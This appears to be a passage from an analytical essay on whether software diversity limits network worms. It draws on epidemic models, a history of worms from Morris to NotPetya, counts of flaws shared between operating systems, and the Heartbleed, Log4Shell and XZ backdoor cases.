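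In *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure against Software Defects?*, Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues (2007) studied software diversity in routers, the machines that pass traffic through the internet. They concluded that the alternatives should come from separate code bases, which often means separate vendors, because one vendor's versions usually share a lot of code. They also showed why averages mislead. On the Abilene backbone network, they gave most routers one implementation and the rest another, then made each implementation fail in turn. The largest group of routers still connected to one another averaged half of the network across the two failures, but only 18% when the more common implementation failed.

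The example with two platforms also assumes that the second is as secure as the first. If its chance of being compromised is 30% instead of 10%, the expected loss doubles to 20% of hosts and the chance of losing any hosts rises to 37%. The chance of losing all of them is 3%, still lower than with one platform. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) similarly concluded from simulations that diversity does not always make a network more secure and that much depends on the quality of the added implementations.

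### Giving neighbours different software

In the model so far, any host can contact any other. Newman writes in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* that this kind of model assumes that contacts are random, that everyone has about the same number of them, and that each is equally likely to pass on the infection. Newman says none of these assumptions is correct in real life. A laptop in an office may be able to reach the file server but not the laptops in another branch, and a worm that travels by email follows people's address books. In such networks, a worm's reach depends on which hosts run the vulnerable software as well as how many do.

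Suppose 100 hosts are in a row and each can contact only the hosts next to it. Half run Windows and half run Linux, so the share vulnerable to a Windows worm is 50%. If the first 50 hosts are the ones running Windows, a worm that starts on one of them can infect all 50. If Windows and Linux hosts alternate, the worm never leaves the host it starts on.

Mathematicians call this graph colouring. Each software package is a colour, and the aim is to colour the hosts so that no link joins two of the same colour. In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) designed methods for assigning packages to machines in this way. They tested the methods in simulations on a network built from logs of email between users at their own institution. Hybrids of several methods withstood attackers' attempts to corrupt the assignment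 better than any single method did.

In *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (2005), O'Donnell and Sethu calculated the epidemic threshold, the spreading rate above which an infection takes hold, for two other networks. One was a map of the routes between the large networks that used IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. The other was a random graph, in which chance alone decides which nodes are linked. Assigning different software at random raised the threshold, and assigning it by algorithm raised it further.

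In *Node diversification in complex networks by decentralized colouring* (2019), Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues simulated 1,000 nodes with an average of 15 links each. Nodes took turns switching to whichever colour was least common among their neighbours. With ten colours, hardly any link still joined two nodes of the same colour. Had the nodes picked from ten colours at random, each would have had about 1.5 neighbours of its own colour, which is enough for a worm to keep spreading. The same method, with a handful of colours, also broke a real university email network of 1,133 nodes and 5,451 links into small pieces.

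Ten kinds of software that do the same job are hard to find, though. O'Donnell's doctoral thesis, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, attributes this to both business and technical reasons. With fewer kinds available, where each one is placed matters more. Newell, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues show that finding the best placement is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network, but they also describe a quick method that comes close to the best. Real networks also change, and *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that repeatedly changing the placement may involve a lot of reconfiguration.

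Changing a network's links may be easier than changing its software. Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, kept each node's software the same and let nodes cut risky links and add safer ones. In simulations on three real network layouts, this reduced vulnerability to spreading attacks more than colouring did, while keeping the network connected. The method requires operators to be able to switch links on and off.

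A more basic limit of colouring is that the arrangement of software makes no difference if every host can contact every other, as when a worm guesses internet addresses. Colouring can also conflict with keeping a network running. Caballero and colleagues found that small router networks stay connected best if whole contiguous regions run the same implementation, so that a failure takes out one region and leaves the others intact. That layout is close to the worst possible against a worm that spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

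### Networks with hubs

Many real networks have hubs, a few nodes with far more links than the rest. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, simulated infections on such networks with up to 8.5 million nodes. In their model a cured node can catch the infection again, so they measured the share of nodes infected in the long run. They found no threshold below which an infection must die out. However slowly it spreads, it can persist in a large enough network, because hubs have so many links that some hub is nearly always catching the infection and passing it on.

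That sounds worse for diversity than it is. In their network, where each new node arrives with three links, the infected share is approximately

2 exp(−1/(3λ)),

where λ is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of cure. At λ = 0.1 this is about 7% of nodes. At 0.05 it is 0.25%, and at 0.02 about one node in nine million, which in practice means that the infection is gone. If only a random share *f* of nodes is vulnerable, *f*λ takes the place of λ in the equations. Making half of the nodes immune at λ = 0.1 therefore cuts the infected share from 7% of all nodes to about 0.13%. On such a network, diversity cannot strictly rule out an outbreak, but against a slow infection it does far more than halve the damage.

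Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why many of 814 viruses recorded from 1996 to 2000 survived for months at very low levels, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. A network with hubs produces this pattern, but these viruses travelled along links between people, through infected files and email attachments. They wrote that real data had never shown a virus growing exponentially. In July 2001 Code Red, which guessed addresses and so did not depend on links between people, did grow exponentially in its early hours.

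The missing threshold is also partly an artefact of imagining an infinite network. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that a finite network with hubs does have a threshold. Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility*, calculated one for a network whose links are spread roughly as on the internet, but with a limit on how large hubs can get. If fewer than 17% of the nodes are vulnerable, and they are scattered at random, they form only small clusters. A worm that can move only along links then stays within one cluster however fast it is. This is the case in which diversity stops even a fast worm, and a 50% cap would be far too loose to achieve it. (This is not the 17% of Gorman and colleagues, which applies to flaws concentrated on the hubs.)

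Hubs are also an obvious place for defenders to start. In one of the networks that Callaway and colleagues studied, removing the best-connected 1% of nodes broke all long-range connections. Putting resistant software on those nodes would have the same effect on a worm without cutting off anyone's traffic. But a flaw in software that is common among hubs is unusually dangerous. Gorman remarked in 2004 that no worm had yet exploited a platform that both had a large market share and sat at the core of the network. At the core, Cisco had an estimated 86% of the router market.

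### Uneven spread and a changing share

Some worms guess addresses but favour those nearby. Code Red II aimed seven out of eight attempts at addresses near its own. Staniford and colleagues thought this helped it spread quickly inside an organisation once it was past the firewall, and they found it much harder to model than random guessing. Against such a worm, a platform's national share can be misleading. If half of all companies run only Windows and the other half run only Linux, the share vulnerable to a Windows worm is 50% overall but 100% inside each Windows company. Mixing platforms within companies would protect hosts better than mixing them between companies. Tight groups are also harder to diversify. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues found that, for about the same total number of links, colouring worked less well when more of the links ran within groups.

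Infected hosts also differ in how many others they infect. According to *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010), half of the hosts that a typical worm infects never infect another, and more than 98% infect five or fewer, while a few infect many. This is partly because hosts infected late find few victims left. But the equation for *z* holds when the number of victims per host varies no more than random contacts would cause, so real differences between hosts would make it unreliable. *Beyond $R_0$* (2020) shows that with other patterns of variation, a disease with a lower *R* can infect more people in the end than one with a higher *R*. Such differences would also make the threshold unreliable, along with the exact figures between the threshold and the cap. The cap would still hold, because no pattern of contacts lets a worm infect hosts that it has no exploit for.

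The model also treats *b*, *g* and *f* as constants. When Staniford and colleagues fitted their model to Code Red, they likewise ignored patching during the outbreak, machines that people switch off at night, and differences in connection speed. These probably matter little over a single day. Over several weeks, patching lowers *f*, and the worm infects fewer machines than the model predicts. If a worm gains new exploits as it spreads, *f* rises instead. A fast worm's reach is practically equal to *f*, so if new exploits raise the vulnerable share from 25% to 75%, the reach triples, even though the number of platforms in use has not changed.

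## How far past worms spread

In the model, a fast worm infects nearly every host it can enter and no others. Eight well-known worms give some idea of how many hosts that is in practice. The first infected perhaps 5–10% of the hosts on a very small internet, and none of the later ones infected much more than 1%.

| Worm | Hosts it could enter | Hosts infected | Time taken | Basis of the count | What ended the spread |
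|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Some Sun and VAX machines, number unknown | 3,000–6,000 | Hours | Estimates, one of them a guess | Fixes and clean-up within about two days |
| Code Red, 2001 | About 360,000 | 359,000 | Under 14 hours | Traffic to unused addresses | A stop date in the worm |
| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000–100,000 | At least 75,000 | 10 minutes for over 90% | Traffic to unused addresses | It ran out of hosts |
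| Witty, 2004 | About 13,000 | About 12,000 | 45 minutes | Traffic to unused addresses | It ran out of hosts it could find, and crashed many |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Unpatched Windows machines, number unknown | Several million | Months | Infected machines contacting researchers' servers | Slow patching and replacement |
| Mirai, 2016 | Devices with factory passwords, number unknown | About 600,000 at its peak | About four months | Traffic to unused addresses | No clear end; variants took over |
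| WannaCry, 2017 | Unpatched Windows machines, number unknown | Roughly 200,000–300,000 | Days | Police and industry estimates | A kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Windows machines on the networks it entered | Tens of thousands, disputed | Hours | Microsoft's data and victims' reports | It rarely left the networks it entered |

The second column is the least reliable because nobody counted the vulnerable hosts before any of these outbreaks. For Code Red, Slammer and Witty, researchers inferred the number largely from where the outbreak's growth levelled off. The finding that these worms infected nearly all vulnerable hosts is therefore partly a result of the method, which misses any vulnerable host that the worm never contacted.

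### Morris and the 10% guess

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to disrupt the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. It ran only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers with Berkeley-derived Unix. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 infected machines, out of about 60,000 then online. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, reports up to 6,000.

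The upper figure of 6,000 machines was extrapolated from a guess. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that colleagues at MIT told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected about 10% of MIT's 2,000. The 10% was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that 6,000 was an extrapolation from it, but many wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Some places had infection rates much higher than 10%. A message from Stanford said that the worm had got into most of the Unix machines on campus.

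Eichin and Rochlis concluded from the Morris worm that "Diversity is good". The worm attacked the internet's most widespread operating system on its two most popular types of machine, but most hosts were never in danger. One of its exploits worked on VAXes but failed on Suns, because Morris had not written a Sun version. The worm also guessed passwords, which works on any make of computer, but it carried only Sun and VAX copies of itself, so it could not infect other machines even with a correct password.

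People noticed the worm because of a bug. The worm was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but the check often failed, and copies piled up until machines became extremely slow. Programmers at Berkeley posted the first fixes within 12 hours. GAO says that university experts had cleared the worm from most sites within two days, and that a few changes to the program could have made it do widespread damage. Some sites received the fixes late because they had disconnected themselves for safety. One early warning took more than a day to reach MIT, probably because a major mail relay was off the network.

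### Code Red, on a minority platform

Microsoft released the patch for the flaw that Code Red exploited on 26 June 2001. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because a bug made every copy work through the same list of addresses. A version without the bug began to spread on 19 July, and Moore, Shannon and claffy detected 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours (*Code-Red*).

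Moore and colleagues used a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses that no machine is using. Legitimate traffic has no reason to go there, so a machine that repeatedly tries to contact those addresses is probably infected. However, the method counts addresses, which can differ from the number of machines. Between 2 and 16 August, they saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers gave customers a new address whenever they reconnected, so one machine could be counted many times. The method can also undercount, since all the machines in an office may share one public address. Moore and colleagues conclude that address counts are unreliable over periods longer than a day, so the July figure is more reliable.

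The July outbreak stopped at midnight UTC because the worm's author had programmed it to. Staniford and colleagues thought it had found most of its potential victims by then. Moore and colleagues, however, say growth had slowed but the worm would have infected more hosts if it had continued.

By the time the worm returned on 1 August, owners had fixed some of the vulnerable machines, but how many is uncertain. Staniford and colleagues took the worm's slower growth in August as a sign that more than half were fixed. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day and found only 32% patched when the worm returned. About 275,000 addresses were infected on the first day of the second outbreak, 23% fewer than in July. If the survey is right, owners patched more slowly than the growth rates imply, and Code Red's reproduction number was above 1,000 instead of about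 500. Both figures are far above the threshold. The news coverage before 1 August had little effect, and the patched share rose to 64% only after the worm was spreading again.

Code Red is evidence against equating monoculture with market dominance. According to Gorman, Microsoft's products ran on only 23–24% of the servers connected to the internet at the time. The worm still caused what was then the largest outbreak of its kind.

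Moore and colleagues noticed that the number of active Code Red infections rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Web servers normally run all night, so many of the infected machines were probably not dedicated servers. The researchers suspected that they were office desktops whose users did not know that the machine was running a web server. If so, Code Red spread as far as it did partly because Windows dominated the desktop, and the market share of web servers is the wrong figure to compare its reach with.

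### Slammer, Witty and the end of safety in rarity

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, about six months after Microsoft released a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. Each infected host tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, while one infected with Code Red tried about 11. After three minutes the worm was producing so much traffic that it slowed its own spread.

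Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour. They treat this as a minimum because mistakes in how the worm picked targets kept some infected hosts from ever contacting the monitored addresses. Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but protected hardly any hosts because the worm had already infected almost all of those it could. Blocking was unusually easy because few other programs needed the kind of traffic that Slammer used.

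Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to think a worm could spread among fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines, because a randomly chosen address would almost never belong to one of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many in under an hour, and warned that less popular software was now a viable target.

The Witty worm proved them right 14 months later. It attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems, and Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected at most 12,000 hosts, most of them within 45 minutes. All of these hosts had security software installed, but their owners had almost no time to patch it because the worm appeared the day after the flaw became public. Geer thought the code was too good for anyone to have written in a day, and suspected that its author knew about the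 flaw before it became public.

A rough calculation shows why the rarity of vulnerable hosts did not stop Witty from spreading. There were 12,000 vulnerable hosts among 4.3 billion possible addresses, or about one in 360,000. At Code Red's speed, an infected host would have needed about nine hours to find a victim. The average host infected with Witty made 357 attempts a second, so it needed about 17 minutes. Half of the infected hosts were still active after 12 hours, long enough for each to find more than 40 victims if no other host had found them first. For a worm this fast, even such a small vulnerable share is far above the threshold.

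Witty also had a head start. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds, far too many for one copy to have found by chance, and concluded that the attacker had used a prepared list or machines the attacker already controlled. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that the worm had first targeted a US military base. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes Shannon and Moore's explanation. The dispute matters for identifying who was behind Witty, but a head start affects how soon a worm finishes spreading more than how many hosts it infects.

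Witty did not quite infect every vulnerable host. Kumar and colleagues worked out exactly how the worm chose addresses and found that, because of a mistake by the worm's author, it could never generate about 10% of them, so roughly a tenth of the vulnerable hosts escaped. The count of infected hosts may be too low. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the security firm F-Secure's blog, points out that many infected machines damaged themselves before they sent much traffic, and that others were behind firewalls that may have blocked their outgoing traffic.

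All of this is consistent with the diversity argument. Witty could not have infected many more hosts than it did, because nobody else ran the software. The variety of security products protected everyone else, but not those who had bought this one. Someone who chooses a rare product for their own safety benefits much less than the internet as a whole does.

### From Conficker to NotPetya

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used. Infections built up over several months, and later versions could also guess weak passwords and travel on USB sticks. Infected machines regularly looked for instructions at a changing list of web addresses. Researchers worked out the list in advance, registered many of the addresses and counted the machines that contacted them. Estimates of the peak run from several million to more than ten million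 but, as with the August figures for Code Red, counts of IP addresses were confused with counts of machines. Six years later, close to a million machines were still infected.

In 2016, Mirai attacked cameras, video recorders and home routers. It got in by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password, so it needed no programming error. Its author had prepared versions for several kinds of processor. It infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and around 600,000 at its peak. These devices came from many manufacturers and had little software in common, but they were a monoculture in Geer's sense because the same short list of passwords worked on them. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could be infected again.

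WannaCry stopped spreading largely by luck. The worm first checked whether a certain web address answered, and shut itself down if it did. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found the address in the code on the first day and registered it. The count of 200,000 to 300,000 machines is therefore a poor guide to how many WannaCry could have infected. Most victims ran Windows 7. On Windows XP the worm tended to crash the machine instead of infecting it, much as Code Red II had done on Windows NT 16 years earlier.

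NotPetya struck a month and a half after WannaCry and could use the same exploit, but many organisations had by then patched the flaw. It also stole login details from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others on the same network. If an administrator's password worked throughout a company, one unpatched machine could be enough to expose all the patched ones. A shared password was therefore a vulnerability in its own right, which patching did not fix. The worm first got into many companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks without searching the wider internet. Microsoft's early count was under 20,000 machines. That is hard to reconcile with the shipping company Maersk's statement that it alone had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, although it may have reinstalled machines that were never infected.

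### Why no worm has infected most hosts

Code Red allows a rough estimate of how much platform variety limited a worm's spread. If all servers had run Microsoft's software, instead of 23–24% of them, and the same proportion of copies had been vulnerable, the worm would have infected about 1.5 million machines instead of 360,000. Variety therefore reduced its reach by a factor of about four. But the worm infected only 3.6% of the estimated ten million servers that did run the software, so patches, firewalls, settings and everything else that kept it out of those servers reduced its reach by a factor of about 28. These factors depend on the estimate of ten million, and the desktops that were running a web server by accident make them less certain still. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for platform variety to have been the main limit on the worm's spread.

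In 2008, most of the world's roughly one billion PCs ran Windows, which is about as close to a monoculture as desktop computing has come. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows, had months to spread but infected only around 1% of those PCs. Something other than operating system diversity limited its spread.

Host diversity seems to have done more to limit the spread of the Morris worm. Although the research institutions on the internet in 1988 favored similar computers, the worm could not run on most of the machines. No later worm in the table infected a comparable share of hosts, though the Morris worm infected only a few thousand machines, a small number by later standards.

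Firewalls probably do a good deal to limit how far worms spread, but their effect is hard to measure because the machines they protect are invisible from outside. Moore and colleagues found 390 infected addresses of a type used only on internal networks, and took this as a sign that Code Red had infected many more machines they could not see. Firewalls did little for NotPetya's victims once the worm was inside their networks, and Witty got in through the firewall itself.

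Mistakes in the worms' code also limited their spread, though not reliably. Witty's mistake kept it from infecting a tenth of its potential victims. The bug in the first version of Code Red was much more serious, but it delayed the large outbreak by only a week. Morris's faulty check for existing copies made his worm spread faster, because a machine running several copies attacked more targets, but it also got the worm noticed.

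The attackers' aims also mattered. Mirai's operators had no reason to destroy the devices they infected, because they needed them working to flood websites with traffic. Conficker's operators used their millions of machines for little more than sending spam and selling fake antivirus software. NotPetya, which several Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, was destructive but aimed mainly at Ukraine. Shannon and Moore considered networks of secretly controlled machines a greater threat than worms like Witty, because they are harder to notice and their owners can give them new tasks. An attacker who can build such a network may see little point in releasing a worm that people will notice within minutes.

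These eight outbreaks are a small sample, skewed toward worms that became famous because they were easy to notice. Quieter worms may have gone undetected. None of the eight was adaptive. Shai-Hulud, the self-copying attack that drew the most attention in 2025, spread through a registry of software packages. There appears to be no documented outbreak of an adaptive worm outside a laboratory.

The biggest gap in the record concerns timing. Weaver and colleagues remarked in 2003 that scanning worms had infected relatively few machines because they had either exploited flaws that most owners had already patched or attacked very small populations of vulnerable machines. Geer reports a finding by the security firm Qualys that patching follows a half-life, with owners patching half of the remaining machines in each successive period. With a half-life of 30 days, about 60% of machines would still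 have been unpatched when Code Red struck, 23 days after the patch was released, about a quarter when WannaCry struck, and between 1% and 2% when Slammer struck. Patching alone could then explain Slammer's low reach, but not Code Red's.

Two of the worms in the table struck before most owners could realistically patch. Morris's worm was already loose when Berkeley posted fixes for the flaws it used, but it ran on just two types of machine. Witty infected about nine-tenths of the hosts running the vulnerable software, but there were very few of them. Code Red, Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya attacked more common products, weeks or months after a patch was out. None of the eight worms in the table exploited an unpatched flaw that most hosts shared. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, used several Windows flaws for which no patch existed, but its makers wanted to damage centrifuges at an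 Iranian nuclear plant, and they built in limits on how far it could copy itself.

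## Shared components inside different products

None of those eight worms exploited a flaw that nearly all hosts had. Perhaps such flaws hardly exist, as the second premise of the diversity argument holds, or perhaps nobody has yet written a worm that exploits one. Researchers have counted how many known flaws appear in more than one product, which gives some idea of which explanation is right.

### How often operating systems share a flaw

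In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) compared 11 server operating systems in pairs, counting the flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for both systems in each pair. They used entries from 1994 to 2011 and kept 2,270 flaws after discarding doubtful entries. They then repeated the count, leaving out flaws in optional applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit over a network. This stricter count is more relevant to worms, which have to get in from outside.

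| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | In both | In both, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 | 6 |
| FreeBSD and Windows 2000 | 279 | 495 | 4 | 4 |
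| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 213 | 560 | 1 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu (Linux) | 143 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems from the same family can share many flaws. Windows Server 2003 had 84% of the flaws listed for Windows Server 2008, because the newer system inherited much of the older one's code. Linux distributions, the versions of Linux that different organisations put together, shared fewer flaws than Garcia and colleagues had expected, because each distribution customises its core software.

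In the strict count, no version of Windows shared more than four flaws with any non-Windows system in 18 years, and hardly any of those would have helped a worm. The three that Windows 2000 shared with OpenBSD all concerned TCP and could only disable a machine. The only flaw Windows shared with the Linux systems let an attacker forge answers from the domain name system (DNS), which misdirects traffic but does not give control of the host. On this evidence, no single flaw in the core software would have let a worm spread from Windows servers to Linux servers.

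In the strict count, 130 flaws affected exactly two systems, 43 affected three, and only seven affected four or more. The most widespread flaw affected six of the 11 systems, and it too could only disable machines. Three flaws that gave an attacker control each affected four systems, none of which was Windows.

The earlier example assumed two platforms, each with a 10% chance of falling to a worm in a given year. FreeBSD shared four of its 90 flaws in the strict count with Windows 2000, or about 4%. If shared flaws accounted for 4% of each platform's 10% risk, the chance of losing both would be 1.3%, compared with 1% for fully independent platforms. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 shared roughly half of their flaws, which would raise the chance above 5%. So a second platform from another family gives nearly as much protection as a fully independent one, and a second version of Windows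 gives much less.

The database probably understates the overlap, because it lists a product as affected only if someone has reported it. For instance, Red Hat acknowledged that the most widely shared flaw affected some of its releases, though the database did not list them. On the other hand, Garcia and colleagues may overstate the risk by assuming that one exploit would work on every system with the same flaw, since an attacker may need a separate one for each. They also cite a less reassuring study by Rajnovic, which looked beyond operating systems and found that 21% of 2,356 flaws in US government notices from 2000 to 2010 affected more than one vendor.

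Han, Gao and Deng's *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* examined application software in more detail and found that competing products rarely shared a flaw. Of 2,627 database entries for application flaws published in 2007, 2,037 concerned a single product. The remaining entries described 410 distinct flaws, and only 29 of these were in products that could replace one another, such as two web servers. For 20 of the 29, the researchers found attack code for every affected product, and for 14 of those 20, the same code worked on all of them.

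Han and colleagues found that versions of the same application for different operating systems had the same flaw more than 80% of the time, though in most cases each version needed different attack code. Switching from Windows to Linux may therefore leave a flaw in place if the user keeps the same application.

### What the hosts on one network had in common

*Surviving Internet Catastrophes* (Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2005) measured how many hosts run each product, which counts of flaws don't show. It used a scan of the University of California, San Diego campus that network staff ran in the winter of 2003–04. After removing printers, routers and hosts that the scan could not identify consistently, the researchers had 2,963 computers. Windows ran on 54.1% of them, and Solaris, Mac OS X and Linux on about 10% each. The most common network service, associated with Windows, was open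 on 55.3%.

If every host offering that service had the same flaw, a fast worm with a single exploit could infect 55.3% of the campus hosts. The real share would probably be lower, because Junqueira and colleagues counted two hosts as having the same vulnerability whenever they offered the same service, even though the hosts might run different versions or different programs. They suspected that a university has more varied software than a company or a government agency.

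A defender who knows how hosts differ can get a lot of protection from the variety that already exists. The researchers wanted to back up each computer's files on other computers that a worm was unlikely to destroy at the same time. In a simulation with the campus data, they formed random groups of five computers and checked whether each service and operating system on the first computer was missing from at least one other in the group. This was true for 97.7% of the services and operating systems. When they chose the computers by their software, the figure rose to 99.97% with an average of fewer than three computers per group. Fewer than five copies protected the files against a worm with two exploits, with a probability above 99%.

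This assumes that the defender can see the differences that matter. The scan detected operating systems and open services, but not the code inside them. Two computers with no service in common could still contain the same library, which is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs.

### One library under many brands

A shared component is a library, protocol implementation, update service or tool found inside products that otherwise differ. One example is a compiler for ASN.1, the notation behind SNMP, which nearly everyone relied on, according to Geer. The compiler turns ASN.1 descriptions into working code, so a mistake in it can end up in the products of every company that uses it. Geer did not say how many products that included.

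Researchers measured the effect of a shared component in April 2014, when the makers of OpenSSL announced a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections to websites, mail servers and many other services. The flaw let an outsider read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys.

Codenomicon, one of the two groups that found the Heartbleed flaw, suggested that 66% of encrypted websites were vulnerable. That figure was the combined market share of Apache and nginx, two web servers that use OpenSSL. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated more carefully that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had been vulnerable. At least 44 of the top 100 sites had been vulnerable. Netcraft, which surveys web servers, found the affected feature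 switched on at 17.5% of encrypted sites.

The share was smaller on the internet as a whole. When Durumeric and colleagues began scanning two days after the announcement, 5.9% of all hosts offering encrypted web connections, or about two million, were vulnerable. Some owners had already patched by then, but only 11.4% of hosts had the affected feature, so the original share was probably not much higher than that. Popular sites may have done worse partly because they kept their software up to date. The flaw had entered OpenSSL in a version released in March 2012, and older versions were unaffected.

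The affected products had little else in common. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 families of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers from four manufacturers, security cameras, firewalls, storage devices and a till system for pizza restaurants. In the hypothetical office, the two Linux servers, the three printers and the door camera could all have had the flaw, although no two kinds of device came from the same maker. Microsoft's own web server did not use OpenSSL, so it was not exposed unless its owner had put a vulnerable device in front of it to handle encryption.

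Tor hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteers' machines. Three days after the announcement, 97% of these machines had the affected feature. Premise 2 can therefore hold for hosts in general but fail for a group of hosts that do the same job.

Heartbleed would have made a poor basis for a worm, since it let attackers read a server's memory without giving them control of the machine. That was luck, because in the previous 13 years the OpenSSL project had disclosed six flaws that let attackers run their own code.

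Different kinds of connected device from the same maker can also have similar weaknesses. *Beyond Smart Homes* (2026) compared the types of weakness found in products from different makers. Unrelated products from unrelated makers had almost none in common, while different kinds of product from the same maker had a median similarity of 0.17, and more than 0.5 for some makers. Two products can have the same type of weakness without having the same flaw, so these scores are weak evidence of whether one exploit would work on both. But they suggest that a company gets less variety than it seems to when it buys its cameras and routers from one maker.

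### Log4Shell and the trouble with counting

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity. A flaw in it, which became public in December 2021 and was soon called Log4Shell, allowed attackers to take control of affected devices. CBS News reported that officials thought the flaw had left hundreds of millions of devices exposed.

Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, for those that depended on the vulnerable Log4j code. It first reported 35,863 packages, more than 8% of the collection, but corrected this to just over 17,000, or about 4%, after learning that only one of two suspected parts of Log4j had the flaw. Even 4% is unusually high, because the median security flaw in the collection affects less than 0.1% of packages. Most of the affected packages used Log4j only through another package, sometimes through a chain of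 five or more, so their developers often did not know it was there.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed companies and officials and concluded that the Log4j flaw had affected "virtually every networked organization". Its report, *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), does not estimate what share of hosts had the flaw, and nobody seems to have measured it. A company with 10,000 hosts and one vulnerable server counts as affected, so a flaw can be present in nearly all organisations but only a few percent of hosts.

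Inside the company, a worm that needs Log4Shell for every infection can infect only that one server. A worm that enters through the server and then spreads by some other means, as NotPetya did with stolen login details, could reach many more machines. Log4Shell does not refute Premise 2, which is about hosts, but a ceiling based on the share of vulnerable hosts would be badly misleading for the second kind of worm.

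No such outbreak followed. The board was surprised to find that attackers had generally exploited the Log4j flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The finding is weak because no authoritative source tracks such attacks and many organisations do not record them. Defenders' large effort may partly explain the low level of exploitation. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The way to reach Log4j also varied between products, which would have made it harder to build a single worm that worked on all of them.

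The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. In 2025, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times from Maven Central, and about 13% of those downloads still had the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. These figures count downloads, many of them automatic, rather than hosts. Still, the half-life that Qualys found for patching does not seem to apply to components that owners don't know they have.

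### A flaw that someone put there

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidental flaws that attackers would have had to find. An attacker tried to create a shared flaw deliberately in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package common on Linux.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) traces how this happened. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful improvements. Others pressured the volunteer who maintained it, and Jia Tan gradually took over. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden back door to two new versions. On 29 March, the software developer Andres Freund disclosed the back door in a message headed *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Freund had noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time.

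The number of programs that depended on XZ overstates how far the back door could reach. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ, but the back door targeted only OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but some Linux distributions had modified it in a way that brought XZ in. The back door seems to have been aimed at systems derived from Debian and Red Hat with one common type of processor. Small differences between distributions would therefore have limited its reach even if nobody had found it.

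There is no reliable count of the machines that ran the two versions. The versions were only weeks old and had mostly reached test releases, so probably only a tiny share of Linux servers ran them. With another year, the back door could have reached the standard releases of several major distributions, and then a large part of the world's servers. That would have been much closer to a counterexample to premise 2 than anything a worm has used so far.

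The attack also bears on premise 3. Planting one flaw took more than two years of patient work, but the effort did not depend on how many different products contained XZ. An attacker who compromises a shared component does the work once instead of breaking into each product separately.

### An accidental test in July 2024

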